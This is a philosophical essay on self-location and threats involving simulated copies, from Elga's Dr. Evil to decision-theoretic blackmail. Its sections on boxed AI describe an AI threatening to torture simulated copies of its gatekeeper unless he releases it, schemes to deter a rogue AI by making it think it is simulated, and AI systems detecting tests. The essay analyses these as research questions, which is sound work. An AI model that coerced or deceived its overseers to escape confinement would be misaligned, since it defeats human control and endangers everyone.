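Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, doubts that Al should have any exact credence in being Al. He relies on the distinction between risk and uncertainty drawn by the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land, but she has good reason to give each slot the same probability. Nobody has comparable reason to assign a precise probability to a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks Al's uncertainty about who he is resembles the nuclear case, so Al should have a range of credences, perhaps from 20% to 80%. If he has the same range for being the duplicate, he treats the two possibilities alike without giving each a credence of exactly one half.

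Weatherson applies this to Coma with a story about a horse race. Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows this, so she gives a probability of one in six to the die having landed on 2, but she knows nothing about horses and has only a vague opinion about whether horse 2 will win. Then she hears Mack celebrating next door. She now knows that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won, and her opinion about the die becomes as vague as her opinion about the horse. Similarly, the man who wakes in Coma learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. Elga says the man has no reason to move his credence in heads from 10%. Weatherson replies that lacking a reason to change it doesn't give him a reason to keep it.

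This is a good reply to the proof, but under the invented payoffs, Dr. Evil should still surrender if his range is 20% to 80%, because refusing is then worth between −12 and −78. His range would have to extend below 9% before refusing could look attractive. Weatherson does allow ranges as wide as 0% to 100%. With that range, the expected payoffs wouldn't determine what he should do, though a cautious Dr. Evil would still surrender to avoid the possible −100.

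Weatherson's other main objection is that Indifference leads to incoherence when there are infinitely many duplicates. Dr. Evil makes infinitely many immortal copies of a woman called Morgan and wipes their memories every fifty years. Morgan has two numbers written on her in ink she can't see. The one on her left leg is her number in the series of copies, and the one on her right leg is the number of times he has wiped her memory. If she learned that the left number was 57, only 58 values of the right number, 0 to 57, would be no larger, and infinitely many would be larger. Since Indifference makes all the values equally likely, she would be certain that the right number was larger. But if she learned the right number first, she would be certain by the same reasoning that the left number was at least as large. So she knows in advance that learning one number would make her certain of the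 opposite of what she would conclude from learning the other.

One could object that Dr. Evil has only one duplicate, and that infinity causes trouble for many sensible principles. Weatherson answers with a case in which the infinite outcome has zero probability. Dr. Evil rolls a die and will torture Odysseus if it lands on 6. If it doesn't, he releases him, makes two duplicates and rolls again for both of them, doubling the number each time until a 6 comes up. (If none ever does, he brings everyone back and tortures them all.) Odysseus, who may be any of these people, sees that the next roll gives him a one in six chance of torture. But if he counts everyone who will ever be in his position, more than half of them are tortured, however long the process lasts: one of one, two of three, four of seven. Weatherson describes the argument from infinity as persuasive rather than decisive, which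 seems fair. It shows that someone who accepts Indifference must give up an attractive rule about combining probabilities, but not that Dr. Evil, with one known duplicate, should be 91% sure of anything.

Elga also assumes that two people who feel exactly alike have the same evidence, which some philosophers deny. Timothy Williamson holds that your evidence is whatever you know, and the real Dr. Evil may know that he is on the moon. If so, his evidence rules out his being Dup, and he may refuse. Weatherson concedes that this is not a devastating objection, since Elga would reject Williamson's theory. The theory would also protect Dr. Evil poorly in practice, because it implies only that he may safely refuse if he is Dr. Evil, which he already knew. Dup would have the same thoughts and refuse just as confidently, and the PDF would torture him.

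### The brain race

Elga says he is not entirely comfortable with his conclusion, because Dr. Evil could have used the same trick to protect himself. Before the message arrived, he could have filled the battlestation with brains in vats, each in a state of mind matching his own, and arranged for each to be tortured if it surrendered. On reading the message, he should then think that he is probably one of these brains and so should not surrender.

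Using the payoffs from before, suppose that a guard brain gets 0 if it refuses to surrender. With 100 guards, 102 minds are in the same state, counting Dr. Evil and Dup. Refusing gives Dr. Evil 10, Dup −100 and each guard 0, an average of about −0.9. Surrendering gets all the guards tortured, an average of about −98, so Dr. Evil should refuse.

The PDF can respond by making 1,000 duplicates instead of one and threatening to torture them all if they refuse to surrender. With 1,101 minds in total, refusing is worth about −90.8 to Dr. Evil and surrendering about −9.1, so he should surrender. Elga imagines the two sides escalating into the millions, and he dislikes the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a "brain race".

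| Guard brains | PDF duplicates | Value of refusing | Value of surrendering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −45 | 0 | Surrender |
| 1 | 1 | −30 | −33.3 | Refuse |
| 100 | 1 | −0.9 | −98.0 | Refuse |
| 100 | 1,000 | −90.8 | −9.1 | Surrender |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | −49.97 | −49.98 | Refuse |

One guard brain for each duplicate is enough to make refusal the better choice, because the risk of torture is then the same either way and Dr. Evil gains from his plan. But this protection has a serious drawback. Without guards, he could be certain of escaping torture by surrendering. With 1,000 duplicates and 1,000 guards, half of the minds in his position will suffer whatever they decide, since they all reason alike and so trigger either the PDF's threat against refusal or his own threat against surrender.

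The guards protect Dr. Evil only if he knows about them, since otherwise he has no reason to wonder whether he is one of them. One of Elga's referees objected that this knowledge defeats the scheme. Dr. Evil believes in the guards because he remembers making them, and if he trusts that memory, he should also trust that he is their maker. Elga replies, as he did about the childhood memories, that the memory shows only that Dr. Evil made the brains, since a guard brain would have it too.

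Weatherson notices an easier defense for Dr. Evil. Taken literally, Indifference compares only completely specific predicaments. Suppose Dr. Evil hears of a newly discovered element but not its exact half-life. There is a continuum of possible half-lives, and he may give each exact value a credence of zero. Every completely specific predicament then also gets zero, so similar ones trivially have equal credence, as Indifference requires, and he can still be certain that he is on the moon. Weatherson treats this as a reason to strengthen the principle to cover less specific predicaments. Elga does not endorse the stronger version, but Weatherson suspects that Elga should, given his starting assumptions.

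In *Back to the Future*, Turchin proposes using the same arithmetic to rescue victims. Suppose a malevolent AI is torturing a simulated person. A benevolent AI elsewhere creates a thousand copies of that person's next moment, with the same memories but without the pain. If each copy is as much the person's continuation as the one still being tortured, he should expect relief with a probability of about 99.9%. The malevolent AI can respond by making more copies of its own, and Turchin describes the resulting contest as a war between coalitions of AIs, which the benevolent side wins only if it has far more computing power.

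Turchin's rescue depends on stronger assumptions than the threat against Dr. Evil does. It assumes that only memory connects a person's moments, so that a copy made far away can continue a life as well as the next moment in the same machine can. Even if this is true, the malevolent AI still produces the next moment of torture, and somebody feels it. The thousand happy copies change what the victim should expect, but they don't remove any pain.

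### The same device aimed at an AI

In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed on an internet mailing list that humans could use a similar threat to deter a rogue AI. Suppose that in 2040 people could build either a friendly AI or a rogue one that wants to calculate some number to 400 decimal places and would destroy humanity to get the computing power. Nelson suggested making a public promise in advance. If the friendly AI comes first, its makers will have it simulate the rogue AI they might have built, with the beliefs and observations it would have had. If the simulated AI sets out to destroy humanity, they will switch it off before it finishes its calculation. If it spares humanity, they will let it finish. A real rogue AI that had read the promise could not rule out being the simulated one.

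Nelson later came across the Dr. Evil case and recognized the similarity. Nelson (2007), in *Adam Elga on deterrence*, guesses that Elga himself, if put in Dr. Evil's position, would honestly say that he wouldn't surrender, though Nelson admits that nobody can test this. He also took seriously that his own plan might fail because such arguments don't move people. Nelson (2012), in *Things that could go wrong (version 2)*, observes that humans never change their behavior because of arguments that they may be simulated, and that other powerful minds may share whatever makes us ignore them. The AI might also regard the plan as coercion and ignore it as a matter of policy, or the people of the future might not keep the promise. His earlier list, from 2007, included the possibility that the AI would simulate large numbers of copies of itself, as Dr. Evil does in the brain race.

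In Elga's case, Dr. Evil and Dup live in the same possible world, and Dr. Evil knows that Dup exists. In Nelson's plan, the real rogue AI lives in a world where humanity failed, while the simulated one lives in a different possible world where humanity succeeded. Indifference therefore doesn't apply, and the AI can reasonably think the successful world very unlikely, just as you may think the vat world unlikely. How worried it should be depends on how likely humanity was to succeed and then keep its promise.

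Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, develops the idea with rewards instead of punishments. A future civilization that had built a safe AI and spread across the universe would run many simulations of societies about to build powerful AI. If a simulated AI took over its world but spared the humans in it, the civilization would give it ten real planets, provided that, before it became clever enough to find out whether it was in a simulation, it had bound itself never to harm them. A simulated AI that harmed them could expect at best a server to run on. An AI that wants as many planets as possible loses one by sparing humanity if its world is real and gains ten if it is simulated. It should accept the offer if it thinks the probability that it is in a simulation is more than one in eleven. This is also Dr. Evil's break-even point, since the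 stakes are ten to one in both cases.

Matolcsi denies that this is a threat, because most AIs would be glad that the simulations existed. Whether Nelson's plan is a threat depends on what it is compared with. Switching off an AI that exists only because of the plan leaves it no worse off than if nobody had made the plan, but worse off than if its makers had let it run.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such schemes would work. In *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they discuss a proposal they attribute to AI researchers. Developers would train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one and repeat this several times, hoping that it would never be sure it had reached the real world. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that current AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them,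 and that a superintelligence would have much better evidence. The real world is large enough to contain an explanation of how the AI came to exist, and it reacts to the AI in ways that are hard to fake. If the AI used its full abilities to make a stock trade, a billion human-level trades might follow in response, and its makers could not easily invent a convincing set.

Dr. Evil can't look for such evidence, because Elga stipulates that Dup's experiences match his exactly. Matolcsi's plan partly avoids the problem by having a far more advanced civilization fool a young AI, and by refusing the reward to any AI that stops to check. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI might give some small probability to powerful simulators beyond its world, but has no particular reason to think they would want it to spare humans. The simulators might as easily be offended if it didn't kill the humans. The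 AI would weigh these remote possibilities against the resources of its home planet, which would be very useful to it early on.

Matolcsi replies that the AI has some reason to favor one kind of simulator. Descendants of humanity would be unusually likely to simulate Earth at this point in its history, and some humans have already written down what they intend to reward. He published the proposal partly so that an AI could read it, and he says he would contribute his own resources to carrying it out. A larger reward would also lower the probability that the AI needs to assign. If the reward were a thousand planets, one chance in 1,001 would be enough. But a larger reward helps only if the AI thinks a civilization offering it is more likely than one that would give the same reward for doing the opposite.

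## The boxed AI that claims to have copied its gatekeeper

Dr. Evil could rely on the Philosophy Defense Force never lying and on his duplicate existing. In 2010 Stuart Armstrong, later a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, posted a scenario on the forum LessWrong in which the target can't rely on the threatener's honesty or on the copies' existence. The threatener is an AI that its makers have "boxed", or confined to one computer with a text terminal as its only link to the outside. The target is its gatekeeper, the human who decides whether to let it out. Boxing is an old proposal for handling an AI that nobody yet trusts, and the gatekeeper is its obvious weak point. Yudkowsky once played the AI in two-hour typed conversations, and at least two skeptics released him.

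Armstrong's gatekeeper is called Dave. The AI has failed to persuade him, and he is about to leave when it sends three more messages.

In the first message, the AI says that unless Dave lets it out, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him inside itself and torture each for a thousand subjective years. This threat works only if Dave cares what happens to the copies.

In the second message, the AI adds that it will start every copy in the exact situation Dave was in five minutes ago and replicate his experiences since then. It will torture only the copies who decide not to let it out. This doesn't add victims or worsen their pain, but it gives each of them Dave's view of the terminal and the same decision. In the third message, the AI asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box. Even a selfish Dave now has something to fear, because he may be one of the copies.

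Armstrong later added a condition. Suppose Dave also knows, from the principles on which its makers designed it, that the AI is trustworthy.

### What an original and a copy can lose

| | He releases the AI | He refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The original | The real AI goes free and may kill him and everyone else | The AI stays confined and can't touch him, though it may torture his copies |
| A copy | No box opens, and the AI spares him | No box opens, and the AI tortures him |

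A copy of the gatekeeper can't let the AI out, but as with Dup, giving in would still spare him torture, and the original gatekeeper can't tell that he isn't a copy. Some of the scenario's first readers concluded instead that a copy has no reason to give in, since he has nothing to offer, and that the AI has no reason to bargain with him.

Dr. Evil gave up only a plan by surrendering, but Dave, if he is the original, may be giving control of the world to an AI that has just threatened to torture millions of people. Suppose that Dave is entirely selfish, that the freed AI would certainly kill him, and that a thousand years of torture would be 100 times as bad for him as death. Let *p* be his credence that he is a copy. Counting death as a harm of 1, his expected harm is 100*p* if he refuses and 1 − *p* if he releases the AI, so he should release it if *p* is more than 1 in 101, or about 1%.

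### How likely is Dave to be a copy?

In Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed*, a playful blog essay that calls the trick "simulation capture", the AI says it made the copies five minutes ago. That version is easier to analyze because the number of copies doesn't depend on what Dave is about to do. Suppose the AI claims 3 million copies and Dave, who doesn't trust it, gives the claim a probability of 0.001.

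Dave can use Elga's Indifference principle to divide his credence among people who exist in the same world. The principle does not settle whether a world containing 3 million extra Daves should get more credence for that reason than a world containing one. Two rival rules answer that question, and *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) explains both with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, a machine creates one person in a room. If it lands tails, the machine creates two identical people in identical rooms. Someone wakes up in such a room and wonders how the coin landed.

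Under the self-sampling assumption, she should first give each possible world the probability an outsider would give it, then treat herself as a random pick from the people in that world, so the probability of heads stays at one half. Under the self-indication assumption, she should treat herself as a random pick from all the people who might exist. There is one such person if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, so she gives heads a probability of one third.

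For Dave, each rule starts from an outsider's probability of 0.001 that the AI is honest.

| Possibility | Credence under self-sampling | Credence under self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is lying, and Dave is the original | 0.999 | 0.0003 |
| The AI is honest, and Dave is the original | 0.0000000003 | 0.0000003 |
| The AI is honest, and Dave is a copy | 0.001 | 0.9997 |

Under self-sampling, Dave multiplies 0.001 by the share of copies among the 3,000,001 people in the honest world, and gets almost exactly 0.001. Under self-indication, he first multiplies the probability of each world by the number of people in his position there. The copies get a weight of 0.001 times 3 million, or 3,000, and the original gets a total weight of 1 across both worlds. The probability that Dave is a copy is then 3,000 out of 3,001.

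So the selfish Dave above, who should give in once his credence that he is a copy reaches about 1%, refuses under self-sampling and opens the box under self-indication. Under self-sampling, even claiming 3 trillion copies wouldn't help the AI, because his credence that he is a copy can't exceed his credence that the AI is telling the truth. Under self-indication, a large enough claim makes up for almost any amount of distrust. With 3 million copies, he would reach the 1% threshold even if he gave the AI only one chance in 300 million of being honest. Even under self-sampling, though, a credence of 0.001 would be enough to make him surrender if he thought the torture 10,000 times as bad as death.

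A defender of self-sampling can say that somebody was going to sit at this terminal and read these words whether or not the AI had made any copies, so reading them is no evidence that it did. A defender of self-indication might use the example of a thousand laboratories whose AIs all send the same message, one of them truthfully, but both rules give the same answer there. All the readers live in one world, and 99.97% of them are copies, since there are 3 million copies and 1,000 humans. The rules disagree only when there is a single laboratory and Dave doesn't know whether its AI is lying. Armstrong notes that the frequency of correct guesses can't decide between the rules either, because it depends on whether one counts the people who guess correctly or the runs of the experiment in which they do.

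Both rules have odd consequences. If Dave accepts self-indication, the mere fact that he is reading the message raises his credence that the AI is honest from 0.001 to 0.9997. Bostrom mocked such inferences with a "presumptuous philosopher", who tells physicists not to bother testing which of two theories is true, because one of them implies a universe with a trillion trillion times as many observers and is therefore almost certainly correct. The LessWrong post *The Anthropic Trilemma* describes a person running on a computer who enters a lottery with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. She arranges that if she wins, the computer will make a trillion copies of her for ten seconds and then merge them. By self-indication, she should be 99.9% sure during those ten seconds that she has won, although her chance of being paid is still one in a billion.

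If Dave accepts self-sampling and then gets proof that he is the human, his credence that the AI was honest should drop from one in a thousand to about one in three billion, because if the AI were honest, he would almost certainly have been a copy. This is odd, since his being human doesn't seem to be evidence about the AI's character. Under self-indication, the same proof returns his credence to its starting value of one in a thousand. Both rules have awkward implications, so a threat whose success depends on the choice between them is weak.

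Armstrong's extra condition avoids the dispute. If Dave is certain that the AI is telling the truth, the only possible worlds left are those where the copies exist, and both rules give a probability of 3,000,000 in 3,000,001 that he is a copy. But the condition is hard to satisfy. An honest AI may not be kind, and one of Armstrong's readers pointed out that an honest AI with good intentions could simply promise to behave well. If it threatens Dave instead, that may be because it can't truthfully make that promise.

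The AI would also have to limit its honesty to people outside the simulation. Each copy reads that the AI will make millions of copies of him unless he opens the box. If that were true for every reader, each copy would face an AI that made millions more, and so on without end, so it must be false for most readers. The Philosophy Defense Force was careful about this and left out Dr. Evil's name because Dup was reading too. If Dave knew that his AI never misled anyone, including simulated people, he could infer from its message that he was the original. The AI would need to choose its words more carefully than it does in Armstrong's story.

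### Deciding for every copy at once

Dave may not need to know how likely he is to be a copy. Wei Dai, the computer scientist who originated updateless decision theory, argued that uncertainty about which copy one is shouldn't be treated as a probability. In a mailing-list message, Dai (2002) gives an example in which two copies of a person, A and B, each choose option 1 or option 2, and the original receives the prizes. A's choice wins a good television for option 1 or a worse one for option 2. B's choice wins a stereo for option 1 or the good television for option 2.

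Suppose she would choose the worse television over the stereo if she could have only one, but would rather have a television and a stereo than two televisions. A copy who thinks he is equally likely to be A or B reasons that option 1 gives an even chance of the good television or the stereo, while option 2 gives an even chance of the good television or the worse one. Option 2 therefore looks better to him. But both copies reason this way, so she ends up with two televisions instead of a television and a stereo. The copies mistakenly treat the prizes as alternatives, although she will receive both.

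Dai later put the general point in terms of the axiom of independence, a standard principle of rational choice. The axiom says that if you prefer one prize to another, you should also prefer a lottery ticket for the first to an otherwise identical ticket for the second, whatever other prizes the tickets might offer. *Indexical Uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* explains that this makes sense when the outcomes are possible worlds, because only one of them is actual and what would have happened in the others needn't matter. But copies all exist together, so what happens to one can affect how much another's prize is worth. A second LessWrong post, *Another attempt to explain UDT*, condenses Dai's advice to "You're all your copies at once."

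In 2010 Dai applied this to the possibility that people today are living in a simulation. He wrote that you should regard yourself as all your copies and decide for all of them. You might then act mostly as if you were the original, because the original's choices have the most far-reaching effects. The same reasoning applies to Dave. Only the original Dave can release the AI, and if that matters more to him than anything that could happen to the copies, he should choose as the original should, however unlikely he is to be the original.

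Armstrong developed the idea into a procedure, Anthropic Decision Theory, which uses only what defenders of both credence rules accept: the probabilities an outsider would assign, what the person values, and the fact that identical copies choose alike. In the coin example, suppose everyone who wakes can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and that all of them will pay the same price *x*. If they care about their combined winnings, the expected gain is half of 2(1 − *x*) minus half of *x*, or 1 − 1.5*x*, so they should buy at any price below two thirds of a pound. If they care about average winnings, the expected gain is half of (1 − *x*) minus half of *x*, or 0.5 − *x*, so they should buy only below half a pound. The first group bets as if it accepted self-indication and the second as if it accepted self-sampling, though neither has to decide how likely tails is on waking.

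Under this procedure, Dave compares two outcomes instead of asking who he is. Either all the Daves release the AI, or all of them refuse. If they release it, suppose it kills all 8 billion people in the outside world. If they refuse and the AI is honest, it tortures 3 million copies, and each torture is again as bad as 100 deaths. The table shows how the expected losses, counted in deaths, depend on what a person cares about.

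| Whom Dave counts | Refusing, if the AI is honest with probability 0.001 | Releasing, at 0.001 | Refusing, if the AI is certainly honest | Releasing, if certainly honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, added up | 300,000 | 8 billion | 300 million | 8 billion |
| Himself and his copies, added up | 300,000 | 1 | 300 million | 1 |
| Himself and his copies, averaged | 0.1 | 1 | 100 | under 0.000001 |

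If Dave counts everyone's suffering, he should refuse even if he is sure the AI means what it says. He should open the box only if he considers each thousand-year torture worse than about 2,700 deaths, or if the AI makes more than 80 million copies. If he counts only himself and his copies and adds up their losses, he should open the box whether he barely believes the AI or is sure it is honest. If he averages their losses, he should refuse if he barely believes the AI and open the box if he is sure it is honest. The procedure shows that Dave has to decide whose suffering to count, but it doesn't determine the answer.

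One of the original readers objected to counting the copies only as victims. The reader argued that the copies are Dave, so if he would accept torture to keep the AI confined, each of them would too, and by refusing he does what they would have chosen. This is a good reason for Dave to feel less guilty about refusing, but a weaker reason to leave the copies out of the moral calculation, since a copy who had been tortured for more than a century might well withdraw his earlier consent.

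The method is least helpful to a Dave who cares only about himself, and the AI's third message is aimed at that Dave. Armstrong finds selfishness surprisingly hard to define once there are copies. In the coin example, people who define themselves by physical continuity bet like those who add up everyone's winnings, while people who define themselves by psychological continuity bet like those who average them. For a selfish Dave, the dispute about credence therefore becomes a dispute about who counts as himself. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept, and that agents able to redefine it would want to do so.

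Dai has come to see this as a serious gap. He revisited his 2010 advice with an example in which you will learn at midnight whether you are in a simulation, and nothing you do before then has any wider effect. You own a device that gives you pleasure if you are simulated and pain if you aren't. To decide whether to switch it on, you seem to need to know how likely you are to be simulated, and being told to decide for all your copies doesn't settle how their pleasures and pains should count. Dai calls the updateless answer technically correct but incomplete. He thinks humans do seem to have values that refer to "me", and that updateless theory avoids the difficulty by assuming agents without such values. He considers what to do about this an open problem, and has said he is no longer sure the theory is on the right track.

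About fifteen years after his original advice, Dai also changed the weights, and he now regards influencing the world through his simulated copies as roughly as important as influencing it through an original. He writes with possible simulators in mind as an additional audience. He thinks there are probably universes with far more computing power than ours, and many motives for running simulations besides curiosity about ancestors. Some of his own good luck seems to him more likely in a simulation. He also thinks our civilization is handling the arrival of powerful AI badly, which lowers the value of trying to influence the original world. Only this last reason bears directly on Dave. The more Dave expects some hostile AI to escape whatever he does, the less his refusal protects, and the more the fate of his copies should count in the comparison.

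Slate Star Codex suggests a more literal way of being all your copies. If a mind is a mathematical object, perhaps there can't be two instances of the same mind, only one stream of experience running in several places. Dave would then be in the laboratory and in a million simulations at once. As soon as the AI made the simulated experiences differ from the real ones, 99.9999% of him would be inside the machine. A commenter on the essay replied that an exact replica of you on the Moon would then immediately make you half as conscious on Earth, and someone could send signals faster than light by creating and destroying replicas. The essay presents the idea as April Fools' speculation, and Dai's advice doesn't depend on it, because Dave can decide for all his copies while believing that they are separate people.

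### Could the AI really do it?

Many readers of the 2010 post ignored the philosophy and doubted the AI's abilities. Their doubts are reasonable, but each depends on what kind of simulated people the AI claims to have made.

Dave's only contact with the AI is through a text terminal, and a few minutes of typing can't reveal his childhood, his habits or the wiring of his brain. One reader compared copying him from so little text to compressing a high-definition film into a few hundred bytes. This objection seems decisive against exact copies, unless the AI has a scan of Dave's brain, but it is weaker against inexact ones. An AI trained on a large amount of human writing, as present systems are, could invent a gatekeeper with a plausible life and put him in front of a simulated terminal. The invented man would also remember typing only a few lines and conclude that nobody could have copied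 him.

It is less clear whether the real Dave should worry that he is one of these invented men. The Indifference principle gives him no reason to, because their memories differ from his. Self-sampling requires him to choose a "reference class", the group he imagines being picked from at random. This class includes the invented gatekeepers if it is everyone who reads such a message, but not if it is everyone with exactly his memories. There is no agreed way to choose, and Armstrong compares this to deciding which people an averaging altruist should include in the average. So the objection answers the AI's claim to have copied Dave, but only partly answers the fear that the AI has made him up. It doesn't help if Dave is moved by ordinary compassion, since an invented man's pain would be as bad as a copy's.

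The AI may also lack the computing power to carry out its threat. Torturing 3 million copies for a thousand years each takes 3 billion years of simulated life. If Dave can reach the plug in a minute, the AI would need enough hardware to run about 1.6 quadrillion human minds at normal speed. Frightening Dave takes far less computing power, because the copies need only live through the five minutes before the decision, and no copy can know in advance how long his punishment will last. That still requires running 3 million minds at normal speed, which is a lot for a machine that fits in a laboratory.

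The objection that the laboratory's computer is too small to run the copies holds up better than it first appears to, provided the copies are exact. Even if a copy's beliefs about the computer are part of the simulation, an exact copy has the same beliefs as the original, who has seen the real machine. If the original has good grounds to think it too small, there are no exact copies inside it. An inexact copy can't rely on his beliefs in this way, because the AI could have given him false memories of a feeble computer.

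The AI could try to get around both objections by threatening to make the copies later, after it escapes some other way and acquires more hardware and better information about Dave. The threat would then depend on the AI escaping without his help and still caring about his refusal afterward.

### Why would it bother?

One reader argued that Dave isn't a copy, because the AI speaks of creating copies if he refuses and is still waiting for his answer, so the copies don't exist yet. This fails because a copy made tomorrow will relive today's wait and think that the AI is still waiting. O'Leary, locked in his trunk, can't work out the time for the same reason.

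But the AI's wording undermines its offer to the copies. If it makes exact copies only after the gatekeeper refuses, each copy faces the same circumstances in which he refused and will presumably refuse too. Anyone who opens the box can therefore conclude that he is the original and has just released the AI. Since opening the box can only prevent copies from being made, not rescue a copy from torture, the literal version of the threat comes down to the comparison in the last table.

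Near-copies make this reasoning less reliable. Suppose the AI simulates people who share most of Dave's character but vary in how easily they give in. Some of them will surrender, and a Dave who surrenders can't be sure that he is the original. Armstrong allows people who differ to treat their choices as linked, as long as they will in fact choose as the link describes if they both believe in it. Dave can decide on behalf of near-copies who meet this condition. His refusal doesn't determine what the others do, and he can't refute the threat by reasoning about their choices.

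Others pointed out that, as with threats generally, the AI gains nothing by torturing anyone once Dave has refused. Since he can't see inside the machine, an AI that is free to lie needn't even make the copies. These doubts apply equally to exact copies, near-copies and invented people, and they should push Dave's credence in the AI's claim well below 0.001. Under self-sampling, a credence that low is nearly all the protection he needs. Under self-indication, even a credence of one in three million leaves him as likely to be a copy as not. Armstrong added the case of an AI that Dave knows will keep its word, and these doubts give him no protection there.

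A last objection is that an AI able to simulate Dave accurately could do better than a crude threat. It could run millions of Daves, try a different speech on each, and use whichever one works, so an AI that resorts to a crude threat apparently can't predict him. But the threat may be the speech that worked. Dave has some evidence against this if he notices that he isn't inclined to give in, since a successful search wouldn't have chosen a message that fails. Yudkowsky's answer was that he would always press the reset button, so an AI able to simulate him would know that the threat was pointless. The objection counts against the claim that the AI has made exact or close copies of Dave, but not against the possibility that it is simulating invented gatekeepers, because the AI can make Dave wonder whether he is one of them without being able to predict what he will do.

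### The variant in which answering doesn't help

One commenter proposed a version he considered nastier. If Dave refuses, the AI will create several million simulated people, who may or may not be like him, put each through a conversation like this one, and then torture them all, whatever they answer.

A causal decision theorist who cares only about himself should refuse. If he is simulated, his answer can't save him, and if he is the real gatekeeper, nobody will torture him. An evidential decision theorist has a reason to give in. If he says no, he can infer that the real gatekeeper did too, because he is either that gatekeeper or a copy who exists only because that gatekeeper refused. Copies then vastly outnumber the real gatekeeper, so he is almost certainly a copy about to be tortured. If he says yes, there is at least a chance that the real gatekeeper also said yes, in which case the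 AI made no copies and he is the real one.

How reassuring it is for Dave to say yes depends on how similar the simulated people are to him. If they are exact copies who all answer as he does, saying yes shows that he is the original, and an evidential theorist with selfish motives may well surrender. Suppose instead that they are strangers, and that Dave believes the AI, thinks the real gatekeeper equally likely to say yes or no, and expects half of the 3 million simulated people to say yes whatever the real one said. Under self-indication, his chance of being real is about one in 1.5 million whichever answer he gives, so saying yes is no better evidence that he is real than saying no. Under self-sampling, his chance is two in three if he says yes and one in 1.5 million if he says no. Self-sampling protected him from the original threat, but here it gives an evidential theorist a reason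 to surrender.

This variant doesn't require the AI to know anything about Dave or predict what he will say, so it doesn't matter how little the AI can learn through a text terminal. The AI's shortage of computing power is still an objection, because it has just as many people to torture, and so is the pointlessness of torturing them once Dave has refused. If the simulated people are exact copies of Dave and he decides for all of them at once, the outcomes are the same as before, with 3 million tortures if he refuses and none if he releases the AI. If they are strangers whose choices are not linked to his, his answer has consequences only if he is the real gatekeeper, and then a selfish Dave can refuse without harm to himself. A Dave who cares about strangers would still have to weigh their suffering against the danger of letting the AI out.

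## Refusing every threat as a policy: the Mechanical Blackmail case

Yudkowsky said that in Dave's place he would always press the reset button, reasoning that an AI able to foresee this would never make the threat. His argument didn't depend on pressing the button in time to save the copies, since the AI might already have tortured them.

Dave's other defenses depend on doubts about whether the copies exist and how likely he is to be one of them. Yudkowsky's answer would work even if everything the AI said were true, as long as the AI could foresee that Dave would refuse.

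Being someone nobody bothers to threaten has an obvious advantage, but it is less clear why that person should still refuse if a threat arrives anyway and giving in would do him less harm. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that he should, using a dilemma about money that Soares and Benja Fallenstein described in 2015.

### A program that nobody can stop

In the Mechanical Blackmail problem, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that would publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, she can't stop it herself, and it will stop only if the target sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She would like the money but doesn't want to expose herself, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the target will pay, and her predictions are always right. When the program starts, it sends the target a letter,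 and he has just received it.

The target can't hope that the blackmailer is bluffing or will change her mind, because she can't stop the program once it is running. A causal decision theorist therefore pays, since his choice can't affect whether the program was started, and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. An evidential decision theorist also pays, because once he has read the letter, refusing would be evidence that he was about to lose the million. The blackmailer can foresee that both would pay, so both are good targets. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that either would gladly have paid beforehand for a way to bind himself to refuse.

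A functional decision theorist refuses to pay, even with the letter in his hand. The blackmailer decided whether to run the program by predicting how he would respond to the letter, so whether he receives it depends on what his decision procedure concludes. He reasons that if it concluded "pay", she would foresee this and take his $1,000, whereas if it concluded "refuse", she would foresee that and leave him alone, which is better for him. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that he is ignoring evidence. In their view, an agent should accept that he might have seen different things if he were going to act differently.

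The same paper describes a letter that exploits evidential theorists without threatening them. A homeowner hears a rumor that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. A predictor who never lies finds out whether the rumor is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter from him. The letter says he sent it only because either the rumor is false and she will pay him $1,000, or the rumor is true and she won't. Paying does nothing to the termites, so causal and functional theorists keep their money. An evidential theorist pays, because paying would be proof that the rumor is false. The same reasoning applies to the variant of the boxed AI's threat in which Dave's answer can't help him. An evidential theorist who says yes to that AI does so because his answer is evidence that he isn't a copy.

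### How good the prediction has to be

If the blackmailer never made mistakes, nobody who refuses would ever hold the letter, and there would be nothing to argue about. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also consider a blackmailer who wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09% of the time. Someone who always refuses then loses $900 on average, while someone who always pays loses $1,000, so the functional theorist still refuses. He pays if the error rate is above 0.1%. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which he would pay, but this is probably a slip for 0.11%, since a refuser would lose only $110 on average at the lower rate.)

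Suppose the blackmailer predicts payers and refusers equally well and is right with probability *q*. A payer receives the letter with probability *q* and loses *q* × $1,000 on average. A refuser receives it only when the blackmailer is wrong, and loses (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 on average. Refusing is better only if *q* is above about 99.9%. Even if the blackmailer were right 99% of the time, refusing would cost $10,000 on average and paying only $990.

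If giving in leaves the target worse off by *r* and the threatened harm is *D*, refusing is the better policy when *q* is greater than *D* / (*D* + *r*). The table shows this threshold for some other threats. In its last row, Dave counts only himself and his copies, believes the AI is honest, and values the outcomes as he did earlier.

| Threat | Cost of giving in | Cost if the threatener carries out the threat | Accuracy above which refusing is better |
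|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| The same threat with a larger demand | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | 90.9% |
| The same threat with a tiny demand | $1 | $1,000,000 | 99.9999% |
| The boxed AI's threat to Dave | 1 death | 300 million deaths | 99.9999997% |

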